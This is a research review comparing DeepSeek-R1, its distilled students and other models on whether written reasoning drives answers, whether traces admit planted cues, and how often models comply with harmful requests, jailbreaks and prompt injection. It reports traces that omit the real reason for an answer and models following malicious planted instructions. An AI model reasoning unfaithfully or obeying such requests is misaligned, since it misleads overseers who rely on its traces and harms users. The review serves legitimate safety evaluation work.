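The answer depended on the written solution and hardly at all on the trace. However, the experiment kept the solution fixed, so it tests only whether the trace affects the answer without going through the solution. R1 normally writes the solution after the trace, so the trace could still affect the answer by shaping the solution. A researcher who edits a trace but leaves the solution in place could therefore wrongly conclude that R1's answers don't depend on its reasoning.

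### Does reinforcement learning create the reliance?

Fu and colleagues also concluded that reinforcement learning brings models closer to an ideal causal structure and that distillation does not. In that structure, the answer depends on the written reasoning and not on suggestions in the prompt. A distilled model that relies heavily on its written reasoning can still fail this standard if a suggestion also sways its answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a different standard, and their findings appear to contradict this conclusion.

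Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, make a stronger claim: that only reinforcement learning produces reasoning that a model really uses. They had 16 models reason step by step, then deleted one sentence at a time and asked for the answer again. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share that recover the original answer when the model sees only that sentence and the question. Some of their results are:

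| Model, as Basu and Chakraborty name it | Sentiment: necessity / sufficiency (%) | School mathematics: necessity / sufficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3 / 1.6 | 87.5 / 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 / 44.3 | 91.3 / 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6 / 40.0 | 92.5 / 6.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 / 98.9 | 10.9 / 88.9 |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4 / 96.8 | 15.7 / 83.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 53.7 / 35.8 |
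| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4 / 68.0 | 88.7 / 11.1 |

They class o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models as trained with reinforcement learning and the others as not. However, according to their methods section, the DeepSeek models they tested were R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, not R1 itself. Two of the three models that supposedly show the benefits of reinforcement learning therefore learned their reasoning by imitation.

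The other group, models classed as trained without reinforcement learning, is no more secure. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode (they tested the Fast version), and say they classified it by its behaviour. The argument is therefore circular for Grok, because they placed it in this group since its steps didn't matter, then used it as evidence that steps don't matter in such models. They put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same group. GPT-OSS-120B did have reinforcement learning, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), yet its necessity is among the lowest. Nemotron-Ultra, which they class as not trained this way, comes close to the students' necessity in mathematics.

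The high necessity scores may partly reflect failed replies. The sentiment test asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and the sufficiency prompt includes the review itself. Random guessing would match the original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it in only 1.6 per cent of cases. It is far more plausible that most of its replies contained no readable answer, for example because they ran out of space, than that it nearly always reversed its verdict. The students' sufficiency scores on this test, 44 and 40 per cent, are also below half. Unreadable replies would presumably count as changed answers in the necessity test too, which would raise the necessity scores.

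After correction for the mislabelling, the study and Lewis-Lim and colleagues both find that the students' answers depend on what they write. The apparent conflict over reinforcement learning is between the results for o4-mini, whose scores are the least credible, and those for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. The studies also measure different things on different tasks. A trace can be essential as a whole even if no single sentence in it is. For example, Kimi-K2.5 gained 94 points in school mathematics from reasoning step by step, but deleting a sentence changed its answer only about 1 per cent of the time.

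Following a model through training gives better evidence. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with rule-checked rewards does not generally make answers depend more on the trace. The paper's explanation is that models can solve many of the tasks without written reasoning, so accuracy can rise while that dependence stays the same. Basu and Chakraborty themselves cite a study by Han and colleagues in which such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points, but Fu and colleagues saw steady improvement during training by their own standard. The effect probably depends on the task and the measure, and none of these results supports treating reliance on the trace as a sign of reinforcement learning.

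*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which argues that task difficulty shapes the causal role of written reasoning, also makes the mistake about the students' training. It repeats part of its analysis on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and calls the model "RL-trained". It also alters the numbered steps that the student writes after its trace, not the trace itself. Even with those steps unaltered, the student scored 38.5 per cent on school mathematics in this set-up, against the roughly 85 per cent that DeepSeek reports, so it was not working normally.

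### Tracing the dependence inside the students

Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied how information passes from the reasoning trace to the answer in the 1.5B, 7B and 8B students. Language models use attention to draw on earlier tokens, and each layer has many attention heads that do this differently. Answer tokens attended substantially to the trace. As the answer progressed, the attention of certain heads in the middle layers moved forward through the trace, often stopping near a "wait" or an "alternatively", where the first solution tends to end.

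One of these heads helped explain an error. The 1.5B student was simplifying an expression to the form $Ar^2 + Br + C$ and wrote "C is 0", although the constant was −24. The head attended strongly to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ is just 0 and can be ignored. The student had apparently used the 0 from the cubic term as the constant.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the answer depends on the trace, which attention alone doesn't show. They ran a student on two nearly identical questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and the same question about a hexagon, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying the activations of the single trace token that stated the answer moved the result by up to about 0.5, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the answer flipped completely).

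This experiment gives causal evidence only that the student takes its answer partly from the conclusion stated in its trace. The token belonged to the trace's closing phrase, where the answer already appears, so the result doesn't show that the earlier steps mattered. Zhang, Lin and colleagues note that the questions were artificial and that the findings may not generalise to the full R1.

*Thought Anchors* (2025), by Bogdan, Macar, Nanda and Conmy, introduced an influential way to test the earlier steps, developed on an R1-Distill student. For each sentence in a trace, the method generates 100 new continuations and measures how much the sentence shifts the final answers. According to Basu and Chakraborty, it identifies planning and backtracking sentences as especially important. Later researchers have adapted the resampling to other questions, including where a model decides to refuse.

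Resampling is a fairer test than deletion of how much a sentence matters. When a researcher deletes a sentence, the later ones stay the same and may repeat the missing fact or make no sense without it. With resampling, the model writes a new continuation that fits. However, Boppana and colleagues say that a thorough analysis of this kind can require a prohibitive amount of computation for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so it remains open whether the same kinds of sentence matter in R1.

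Boppana and colleagues' probes offer a partial check on whether written reasoning is faithful. In R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes also detected large shifts in the predicted answer. This fits the idea that such sentences often reflect real changes rather than just a habit of style. However, results were inconsistent on whether the shifts happened at the same point as the sentences, so a given "wait" may still have no effect.

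### Do traces mention a planted cue?

In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' cue test, reliance on the trace and faithfulness did not always go together. The 7B and 8B students often grew more confident in the suggested answer as they wrote, even when the trace never credited the cue. In QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, confidence in the suggested answer started high and stayed fairly level, even when the trace did credit the cue. The students' rising curves may again partly reflect their poor immediate answers, but that problem doesn't affect the reinforcement-learned models' flat curves, which show that a trace can openly give the reason for an answer without having had much influence on it.

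Young ran a larger cue test on 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. It used 498 questions, and the cues always pointed to a wrong answer. Besides a professor's opinion and metadata, they included a claim that the model had chosen this option before, a description of how the grading system works, and an answer key said to be stolen. A sixth cue only reordered the options, so it is not part of the rates below. R1 was among the 12 models, but none of its students was. QwQ-32B is the only model that both studies tested:

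| Model | Metadata cue: CommonsenseQA / GPQA (%) | Professor cue: CommonsenseQA / GPQA (%) | Young's five text cues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | – | – | 74.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 72 / 33 | 42 / 41 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68 / 44 | 40 / 42 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 41 / 17 | 33 / 43 | – |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7 / 0 | 34 / 51 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2 / 0 | 42 / 46 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1 / 1 | 2 / 11 | – |

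The two middle columns come from Lewis-Lim and colleagues, who adjusted them for switches that would have happened by chance. The students credited the professor cue about as often as the reinforcement-learned models did, and far more often than the chat model. Imitating R1's text seems to be enough to teach this habit. The two small students almost never credited the metadata cue, and the 32B student credited it roughly half as often as QwQ-32B. How well the students appear to match the reinforcement-learned models therefore depends on which cue a study uses, especially for the small students.

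R1's 74.8 per cent can't be compared directly with the students' figures, because Young used different questions, more explicit cues and another judge. They can be compared indirectly through QwQ-32B, which was in both tests. R1 scored 18.5 points above it in Young's test, while the 32B student scored 13.5 points below it when Lewis-Lim and colleagues' four figures are averaged. This suggests that R1 acknowledges cues more often than its students do, but the estimate combines two quite different tests.

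Even R1's own rate is uncertain. Young reports that Chen and colleagues earlier found 39 per cent, and attributes the difference to his more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the hosted model. His second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave R1 94.8 per cent on the same traces. The choice of method also changes the ranking of the 12 models, with Qwen3.5-27B first by the second method and seventh by the main one.

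How often traces cited the cue as a reason for the answer also depended on the type of cue. Across all 12 models, the rate was 79.4 per cent for the supposedly stolen answer key and 35.5 per cent for the model's own supposed earlier choice.

Size predicts these rates poorly. The number of active parameters explained about 7 per cent of the variation between models ($R^2 = 0.07$), and two dense 32B models, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent. Young concludes that training method and model family matter more. The wide spread between models of the same size suggests that something other than size matters, but it isn't enough to show that training method is the cause. Young lists reinforcement learning in the training of all 12 models, so the study has no distilled model for comparison. He has released the prompts and code, so anyone able to run the R1-Distill models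 could add them to the same test.

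## Safety tests of the parent, the students and their base models

A safety benchmark measures how often a model complies with requests it should refuse. A student's rate is hard to interpret on its own, but there are three obvious models to compare it with. Comparing the student with R1 shows whether it is a good stand-in, and comparing it with its base model shows what distillation changed. Comparing it with the instruction-tuned model of the same family, such as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for the 14B student, shows which of two models built on the same base is safer to use.

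The last two comparisons are the same for the 70B student because its base model was already instruction-tuned. The other five students started from base models without safety tuning, so distillation could not have removed any.

### What a drop against the chat model shows

In the Chinese-language test by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave responsible replies, which decline and offer positive guidance, to 63.7 per cent of risky questions. The 14B student did so for 50.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues treat the 13.2-point gap as a loss from distillation, but they did not test Qwen2.5-14B, from which both models descend. Here is how the same gap would read for three invented scores of that base model:

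| Supposed score of Qwen2.5-14B (%) | Effect of Alibaba's chat tuning (points) | Effect of distillation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | +53.7 | +40.5 |
| 50.5 | +13.2 | 0 |
| 60.0 | +3.7 | −9.5 |

Distillation lowered the score only if the base model started above 50.5 per cent, which would be surprising for a model trained only to continue text. If the base model scored 10 per cent, for example, distillation made it much more responsible, but Alibaba's chat tuning improved it more.

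*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 70B student with two of its ancestors, one of them untuned. Meta built Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from the untuned Llama-3.1-70B, and DeepSeek then built the student from the instruction-tuned model. GPT-4o compared pairs of responses and judged which was safer. It judged the student's response safer in 76.6 per cent of comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B. Against Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, it judged the student's response safer in 32.3 per cent and the instruction-tuned model's safer in 45.7 per cent. The student therefore looks much safer than Llama-3.1-70B and somewhat less safe than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but only the second comparison isolates the effect of DeepSeek's fine-tuning. The 350 pairs came from responses that a safety classifier had flagged, so these figures are not rates for ordinary harmful requests.

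### R1 in DeepSeek's own tests

*DeepSeek-R1* reports average scores of 95.0 per cent for R1 and 96.3 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 on six public safety benchmarks, and concludes that R1 is about as safe as other leading models. These averages include the effect of an external filter that DeepSeek calls its risk control system. The filter checks each user query against a list of keywords and sends any conversation that matches to V3, along with a set of safety standards. V3's verdict determines whether the service retracts the reply. Someone who downloads R1's weights doesn't get this filter.

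Without filtering, R1's average is 85.9 per cent, but this figure obscures most of the change. The paper gives a separate unfiltered score for only one of the six benchmarks, HarmBench, where R1 falls from 89.3 to 35.0 per cent. The average combines that score with the filtered scores for the other five.

DeepSeek's in-house test is more informative because its results cover every category with and without the filter. It has 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and GPT-4o classifies each reply as safe, unsafe or a rejection. A safe reply engages with the question and warns about the risks, while a rejection declines to answer.

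| Model | Discrimination, unsafe (%) | Illegal behaviour, unsafe (%) | Harmful behaviour, unsafe (%) | Ethical issues, unsafe (%) | Overall, unsafe (%) | Overall, rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 20.3 | 17.3 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 17.6 | 8.1 |
| V3 with filter | 8.1 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 25.4 |
| R1 | 19.7 | 28.9 | 32.5 | 16.9 | 25.2 | 5.6 |
| R1 with filter | 9.1 | 6.6 | 13.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 27.3 |

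R1 and V3 are about level on discrimination, but R1 gives many more unsafe replies about illegal and harmful behaviour. DeepSeek writes that R1 handles illegal behaviour exceptionally well. This fits the results with the filter, where illegal behaviour has the fewest unsafe replies of the four categories, but without the filter it has the second most. The unfiltered row is the relevant one for researchers who work with the open weights.

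### Why outside tests look worse

The study that described the stages of R1's reasoning traces also tested R1 and V3 on 200 HarmBench requests. R1 gave harmful answers to 30.0 per cent of them and V3 to 18.0 per cent, and the study concluded that R1 is substantially less safe. The gap was largest for requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where R1 answered harmfully 46.4 per cent of the time and V3 3.6 per cent. For harassment, the rate was 5.3 per cent for both models.

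DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench score to copyright, since R1 writes out song lyrics on request. Copyright can't explain the outside result, because none of its six categories covered it. The choice of requests still matters a great deal, as do the filter and the treatment of the trace. These are the HarmBench figures for direct requests, all converted to unsafe rates:

| Test | R1, unsafe (%) | V3, unsafe (%) |
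|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, filter on, R1's trace included | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek, filter on, R1's trace hidden | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek, filter off, R1's trace included | 65.0 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek, filter off, R1's trace hidden | 42.0 | 33.0 |
| Outside test, 200 requests without copyright | 30.0 | 18.0 |

(V3 writes no separate trace, so its figure is the same in both rows.)

The two accounts disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In DeepSeek's own results, R1 also scores below V3 on both HarmBench and the in-house test when the filter is off. DeepSeek reaches its reassuring conclusion by leaving the filter on and averaging HarmBench with five benchmarks on which R1 scores above 94 per cent. The outside team used a single benchmark, on which R1 does unusually badly, and judged the responses with Llama-Guard, a classifier that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text, instead of GPT-4o.

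None of this shows that learning to reason made R1 less safe, because V3 is not R1's base model. V3 and R1 were both trained from V3-Base, just as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the 14B student share a base model. R1 had its own safety training in its last 400 steps. Its higher rates could mean that this training was weaker than V3's, or that long reasoning makes refusal harder to learn. Testing Dev3, the unreleased checkpoint from before R1's final reinforcement learning, would help to distinguish these explanations.

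### R1 under jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's safety training. Without the filter, jailbreaks in DeepSeek's test raised R1's rate of unsafe responses from 25.2 to 85.9 per cent, and V3's from 17.6 to 36.4 per cent. With the filter on, R1's rate under jailbreaks was 4.3 per cent, because the system rejected 87.3 per cent of the prompts.

Unfiltered R1 was also easy to jailbreak in other tests, but not consistently easier than V3. When the outside team added attacks to its 200 HarmBench requests, R1's rate rose to 72.5 per cent and V3's to 66.0, a gap of 6.5 points compared with nearly 50 in DeepSeek's test. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that another set of jailbreaks succeeded 73.9 per cent of the time against R1 and 84.6 per cent against V3.

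The most widely reported success rate is higher still, at 100 per cent. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on R1 and that all of them worked. With so few prompts, this result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 94 per cent.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested R1, along with the updated R1-0528 and V3.1, none of which is a student. It ran the weights itself, so DeepSeek's filter did not affect the results, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists security among the areas in which DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that, under jailbreaking,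 DeepSeek's "most secure" model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. If all three DeepSeek models took that test, the original R1 complied with at least 94 per cent. CAISI also found that R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in its input.

### All six students and R1 in one English test

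Jiang and colleagues tested the whole R1 family on StrongReject, which contains 310 requests that violate common usage policies, and on 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. Llama-Guard judged the responses. The last column gives the share of requests that drew at least one unsafe response in a smaller run, with five attempts at each of 60 StrongReject requests. The table includes QwQ-32B-Preview for comparison.

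| Model | StrongReject, unsafe (%) | WildJailbreak, unsafe (%) | StrongReject, unsafe at least once in five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80.8 | 51.2 | 88.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.6 | 50.4 | 85.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.4 | 51.2 | 81.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.2 | 45.2 | 73.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 49.5 | 42.8 | 68.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 44.7 | 32.8 | 66.7 |
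| R1 | 15.3 | 37.2 | 21.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 2.9 | 36.0 | 6.7 |

On StrongReject, the larger students are safer than the smaller ones in both the Qwen and Llama families. The 8B Llama student is about 10 points safer than the 7B Qwen student, but model family may not be the reason, because the 7B student's base was specialised in mathematics. The 70B Llama student is the safest of the six, but it is also the largest and the only one that started from a safety-tuned model.

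R1 is far safer than any student on StrongReject. On WildJailbreak, the 70B student does slightly better than R1, by 4.4 points (11 of 250 prompts). In the smaller run with sampled responses, the two were within a point. A researcher using the 70B student as a stand-in for R1 would greatly overestimate R1's compliance with StrongReject requests but get roughly the right rate for WildJailbreak.

R1's safety training could explain this pattern if it taught the model to refuse plain requests but not disguised ones. R1's size is a less convincing explanation, since QwQ-32B-Preview did better on StrongReject with a twentieth of the parameters. DeepSeek's filter is another possible explanation. Jiang and colleagues list the official API as the source of R1's sampling settings, so they may have tested R1 through DeepSeek's service. If so, the filter could have blocked some of the plainer requests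 before they counted against R1.

Starting from a chat model does not guarantee safety either. Sky-T1-32B-Flash, an open reasoning model that NovaSky-AI trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, gave unsafe responses to 48.6 per cent of the StrongReject requests. The 32B student, which started from the untuned base, did so for 49.5 per cent. At the 8B size, Skywork-o1, which started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had an unsafe rate of 33.9 per cent, compared with 53.4 per cent for the 8B student. The models' training data also differ, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the starting point.

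### The 70B student, its base and R1

The test by Zhou and colleagues includes R1, V3, the 70B student and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is the student's real base. It therefore allows a comparison with the parent and a true before-and-after comparison on the same prompts. The rates below are unsafe replies for the first four tests and successful attacks for the last two:

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (%) | 70B student (%) | V3 (%) | R1 (%) | o3-mini (%) |
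|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench: requests barred by laws and company policies | 47.1 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 48.4 | 29.9 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 72.9 | 77.7 | 85.4 | 92.6 | 19.1 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 29.6 | 56.8 | 17.8 | 50.4 | 4.6 |
| Phishing conversations | 96.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 82.1 | 74.6 | 84.6 | 73.9 | 56.6 |
| Prompt injection | 25.1 | 39.0 | 34.3 | 40.2 | 15.5 |

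(Prompt injection plants instructions in a model's input to override its intended task.)

The student did worse than its base on five of the six tests, and by 27 points on the code interpreter test. This is evidence that DeepSeek's fine-tuning weakened the safety of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. But the student resisted jailbreaks better than its base, and within AirBench it was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity. The loss was therefore not consistent across all the safety tests, although Zhou and colleagues write that it was.

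On these tests, the parent and student score within 7 points of each other except on help with cyberattacks, where R1 is 15 points worse. AirBench is the most similar to StrongReject because its prompts also request harmful things outright. But R1 leads the 70B student by only 5.6 points on AirBench, compared with 29 on StrongReject, which makes it harder to attribute the StrongReject gap to R1's safety training alone.

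The rate of harmful compliance also doesn't measure how much help a model gives. R1 and the student both attempted phishing in all 200 conversations, but an automatic grader scored R1's persuasiveness and other social skills at 2.89 out of 5 and the student's at 1.96. Two models with the same rate can therefore pose different risks, and tests of a small student are likely to underestimate R1's risk.

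R1 fully answered 96.0 per cent of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and the student fully answered 94.8 per cent, so neither model's safety came from refusing everything.

### The students in Chinese

The multiple-choice questions by Zhang and colleagues cover risky content in five areas. For the questions a model should refuse, the researchers recorded how often it refused and how often its reply was harmful. A reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful, so the two rates don't add up to 100%.

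| Model | All areas, correct (%) | Discrimination (%) | Violation of values (%) | Commercial violations (%) | Infringement of rights (%) | Specific services (%) | Refused (%) | Harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 54.4 | 38.3 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 58.6 | 48.5 | 59.0 | 7.1 |
| 7B | 66.5 | 36.1 | 82.5 | 90.9 | 76.6 | 44.4 | 60.5 | 3.0 |
| 8B | 76.5 | 64.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 85.1 | 39.4 | 59.4 | 3.0 |
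| 14B | 81.9 | 64.8 | 89.2 | 90.6 | 88.2 | 86.9 | 59.4 | 1.3 |
| 32B | 82.1 | 57.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 96.0 | 62.9 | 0.9 |
| 70B | 82.6 | 62.2 | 91.2 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 55.1 | 3.5 |
| R1 | 71.4 | – | – | – | – | – | 67.6 | 0.7 |

The paper doesn't list R1's results separately, but they can be calculated from its averages for the six students and for all seven models. R1's accuracy is 7 × 73.63 − 6 × 74.00 = 71.4.

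R1 recognises risky content less well than four of its students, including the 8B model, but refuses risky questions more often than any of them. Its safety ranking therefore depends on which of these a benchmark measures. R1 also gave fewer harmful replies than the 32B student, but the difference is only about one reply, assuming a set of 463 questions, which fits the percentages.

Size improves recognition much more than refusal. The 32B Qwen student is nearly 28 points more accurate than the 1.5B, but its refusal rate is only 4 points higher. The 70B student is the safest of the six in English, but in Chinese it refuses least often and has the second-highest rate of harmful replies. That rate is still half the 6.9 per cent recorded for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama saw little Chinese in pretraining and that DeepSeek's samples partly made up for this. If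 they are right, distillation can make the same model less safe in English and safer in Chinese.

Discrimination is the weakest area for five of the six students. They also refused only 20 to 28 per cent of the risky questions about discrimination, compared with 81 to 89 per cent of those about violations of values. The instruction-tuned models refused 26 to 33 per cent and 72 to 90 per cent respectively, so distillation probably did not create the gap. In DeepSeek's in-house test, however, unfiltered R1 did better on discrimination than on illegal or harmful behaviour. A student's weakest category is evidently an unreliable guide to R1's, although the two tests define their categories differently.

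### The o3-mini comparison

In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) sent the same 1,260 harmful prompts to DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. They confirmed 151 unsafe responses from DeepSeek-R1 (11.98 per cent) and 15 from o3-mini (1.19 per cent), and concluded that DeepSeek-R1 is much less safe.

The DeepSeek model the team tested was the 70B student, although the paper's main findings call it "DeepSeek-R1" and its answers to the research questions call it DeepSeek-V1 and DeepSeek-V2. The abstract mentions a "70b version", and the methods section explains that anything larger was incompatible with the team's hardware. The server's graphics card had 48 GB of memory, but the student's weights take up 140 GB at full precision, so the team must have run a compressed copy or kept part of the model in ordinary memory.

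A filter in front of o3-mini blocked 565 of the prompts (44.8 per cent), and Arrieta and colleagues counted every blocked prompt as a safe response. They acknowledge that they therefore tested OpenAI's whole system, not the model alone. Of the 695 prompts that reached o3-mini, it answered 2.2 per cent unsafely. To match the student's total, it would have had to answer 136 of the blocked prompts unsafely, or about one in four. That seems unlikely, but the experiment can't rule it out.

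The result therefore shows that a trial version of OpenAI's service, with its filter, was safer than an unfiltered Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek's samples. The paper's conclusion that DeepSeek-R1 is less safe may still be true, because Zhou and colleagues tested R1 itself and found o3-mini safer on all six of their tests. But the tenfold ratio doesn't apply to R1. Its unsafe rate was, for instance, 1.6 times o3-mini's on AirBench and 20 times o3-mini's on phishing.

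### Judges, traces and languages

The 70B student's unsafe rate was 12 per cent in the o3-mini comparison, 45 per cent on StrongReject and 54 per cent on AirBench. Most of this spread probably comes from the prompts, but the choice of judge also affects the rate. Jiang and colleagues had people label 360 responses from six reasoning models, including the 7B and 8B students. The labellers were unsure about 88 of them. On the rest, Llama-Guard's labels matched theirs 88.2 per cent of the time, compared with 80.9 per cent for HarmBench's own judge and 70.2 per cent for a search for standard refusal phrases. Even Llama-Guard mislabelled about one response in eight, so a gap of a few points between two models may come from the judge's errors.

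The o3-mini comparison used GPT-3.5 as its judge. People then reviewed every response that GPT-3.5 had marked unsafe or uncertain, but none that it had marked safe. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch unsafe responses that the judge missed, so both models' reported rates of unsafe responses may be too low.

Testers of reasoning models must also decide whether to judge the trace. When Jiang and colleagues judged traces and answers separately across the R1 family, 22.4 per cent of StrongReject responses combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer. DeepSeek's unfiltered HarmBench figures for R1 differ by 23 points depending on whether the trace counts. Zhou and colleagues also found traces less safe than answers for both R1 and the 70B student, so the student is a fair guide to its parent on this point.

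Forcing a student to skip its trace has a much larger effect, cutting unsafe responses to StrongReject to 0.3 per cent for every student except the 1.5B, which still gave 4.8 per cent. Hiding the trace from the judge can't explain a drop this large, because about 36 per cent of the family's answers were unsafe even when judged without it. A student's rate of harmful compliance therefore depends on whether the test lets it reason first.

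Language can also change the comparison between R1 and V3. DeepSeek translated its in-house test into 50 languages and scored each reply 5 points if safe, 4 if a rejection and 0 if unsafe. Without the filter, V3 earned 75.3 per cent of the possible points and R1 74.2. Applying the same scoring to the original Chinese and English results gives about 80.8 for V3 and 73.7 for R1. V3's lead of 7 points in those two languages thus shrinks to about 1 across all 50, mainly because V3 does worse in the others while R1 stays about the same. (DeepSeek used only a sample of the questions for less common languages, so the two sets don't match exactly.)

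## Where refusals are decided, and whether safety training carries over

In a chat model that answers immediately, the decision to refuse must come before the first word. A reasoning model writes a trace first, so the decision could come when it reads the prompt, during the trace, or at the start of the answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for where the decision occurs in four open models: the 7B and 8B students, Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B, the only one that was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

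The 1,946 prompts, some plainly harmful and others borderline, came from five safety benchmarks. Every model wrote five reasoning traces per prompt and five answers per trace. GPT-OSS-20B refused so often that the team added 500 borderline prompts to this first experiment, bringing the maximum to 61,150 answers per model.

A judging model read each answer without its reasoning trace and gave it a compliance score between 0 and 1. A refusal scored 0, and any other answer scored the average of two ratings, for how specific and how convincing it was. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, was also one of the four models tested, so it graded its own answers as well as the others'. On 200 sample answers, its scores roughly matched those of GPT-4o-mini, the usual judge for this scoring method.

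### Whether the trace affects refusal

Suppose a model writes two traces for the same prompt. Every answer after the first trace is a refusal and scores 0, and every answer after the second complies and scores 1. The standard deviation is 0 within each trace but 0.5 across all the answers, so the choice of trace explains all the variation. If the answers after each trace were instead split evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 both within each trace and across all the answers, and knowing the trace would not help predict whether the model refuses.

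Yamaguchi and colleagues computed both quantities for every prompt $i$:

$$\text{spread given the prompt} = \sigma[\mathbf{s}_i] \qquad\qquad \text{spread given the trace} = \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j=1}^{k_i}\sigma[\mathbf{s}_{ij}]$$

Here $\mathbf{s}_i$ contains all the scores for the prompt, $\mathbf{s}_{ij}$ contains only those that follow trace $j$, and $k_i$ is the number of traces. The averages over all prompts were:

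| Model | Compliance score | Spread given the prompt | Spread given the trace | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93 |

Once GPT-OSS-20B has written its trace, the outcome is almost fixed. The students keep about half of the spread in their answers, so answers that follow the same trace can still differ in whether they refuse or in how much detail they give.

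Part of each reduction would appear even if the trace had no effect. Suppose a model complies by chance in one of 25 answers drawn from five traces. The spread across all 25 answers is about 0.20, but four of the traces have a spread of 0, so the average spread within a trace is below 0.1.

Stronger evidence comes from prompts where different traces from a model lead to opposite outcomes, but nearly all the answers following any one trace agree. If every answer were a coin toss, five traces with five matching answers each would occur about once in a million prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 such prompts for both the 8B student and GPT-OSS-20B, so the trace clearly matters on these prompts.

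### The first sentence or the whole trace

The team then used 32 of these prompts for each of the two models to find where in the trace the outcome becomes fixed. Following Bogdan and colleagues' resampling method, they generated ten new completions after each sentence of a trace and measured how much the scores still varied.

In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation fell sharply near the start of the trace, often almost vanishing after the first sentence, and stayed low. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually over the whole trace. On these prompts, much of what the distilled model writes after its opening looks like deliberation but rarely changes the outcome. The experiment doesn't cover prompts that a model always refuses or always answers, where the decision may come at a different point.

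To test the effect of the first sentence alone, the researchers started new traces with opening sentences from the student's own traces and sampled 15 completions for each. They report results for 28 openings across six prompts. Openings with almost the same meaning could have opposite effects. For one prompt, the average compliance score was 0.98 after one opening and 0.00 after another.

Nine of the openings describe the request as something a user or another person has asked, and the student's average score was at most 0.07 after each of them. Seventeen others treat the task as the model's own. Their scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, with an average of 0.66.

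The same openings had a similar effect on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. All 11 that scored above 0.5 with the Llama student also did so with the Qwen student, and 12 of the 17 that scored lower stayed below 0.5. The other five had given mixed results with the Llama student, and the Qwen student complied somewhat more after them.

### What else differs between the two models

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may produce reasoning with "the form of deliberation without its full function". This is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of distillation, because the two models differ in many other ways:

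| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Training for reasoning | Imitation of finished text | Reinforcement learning |
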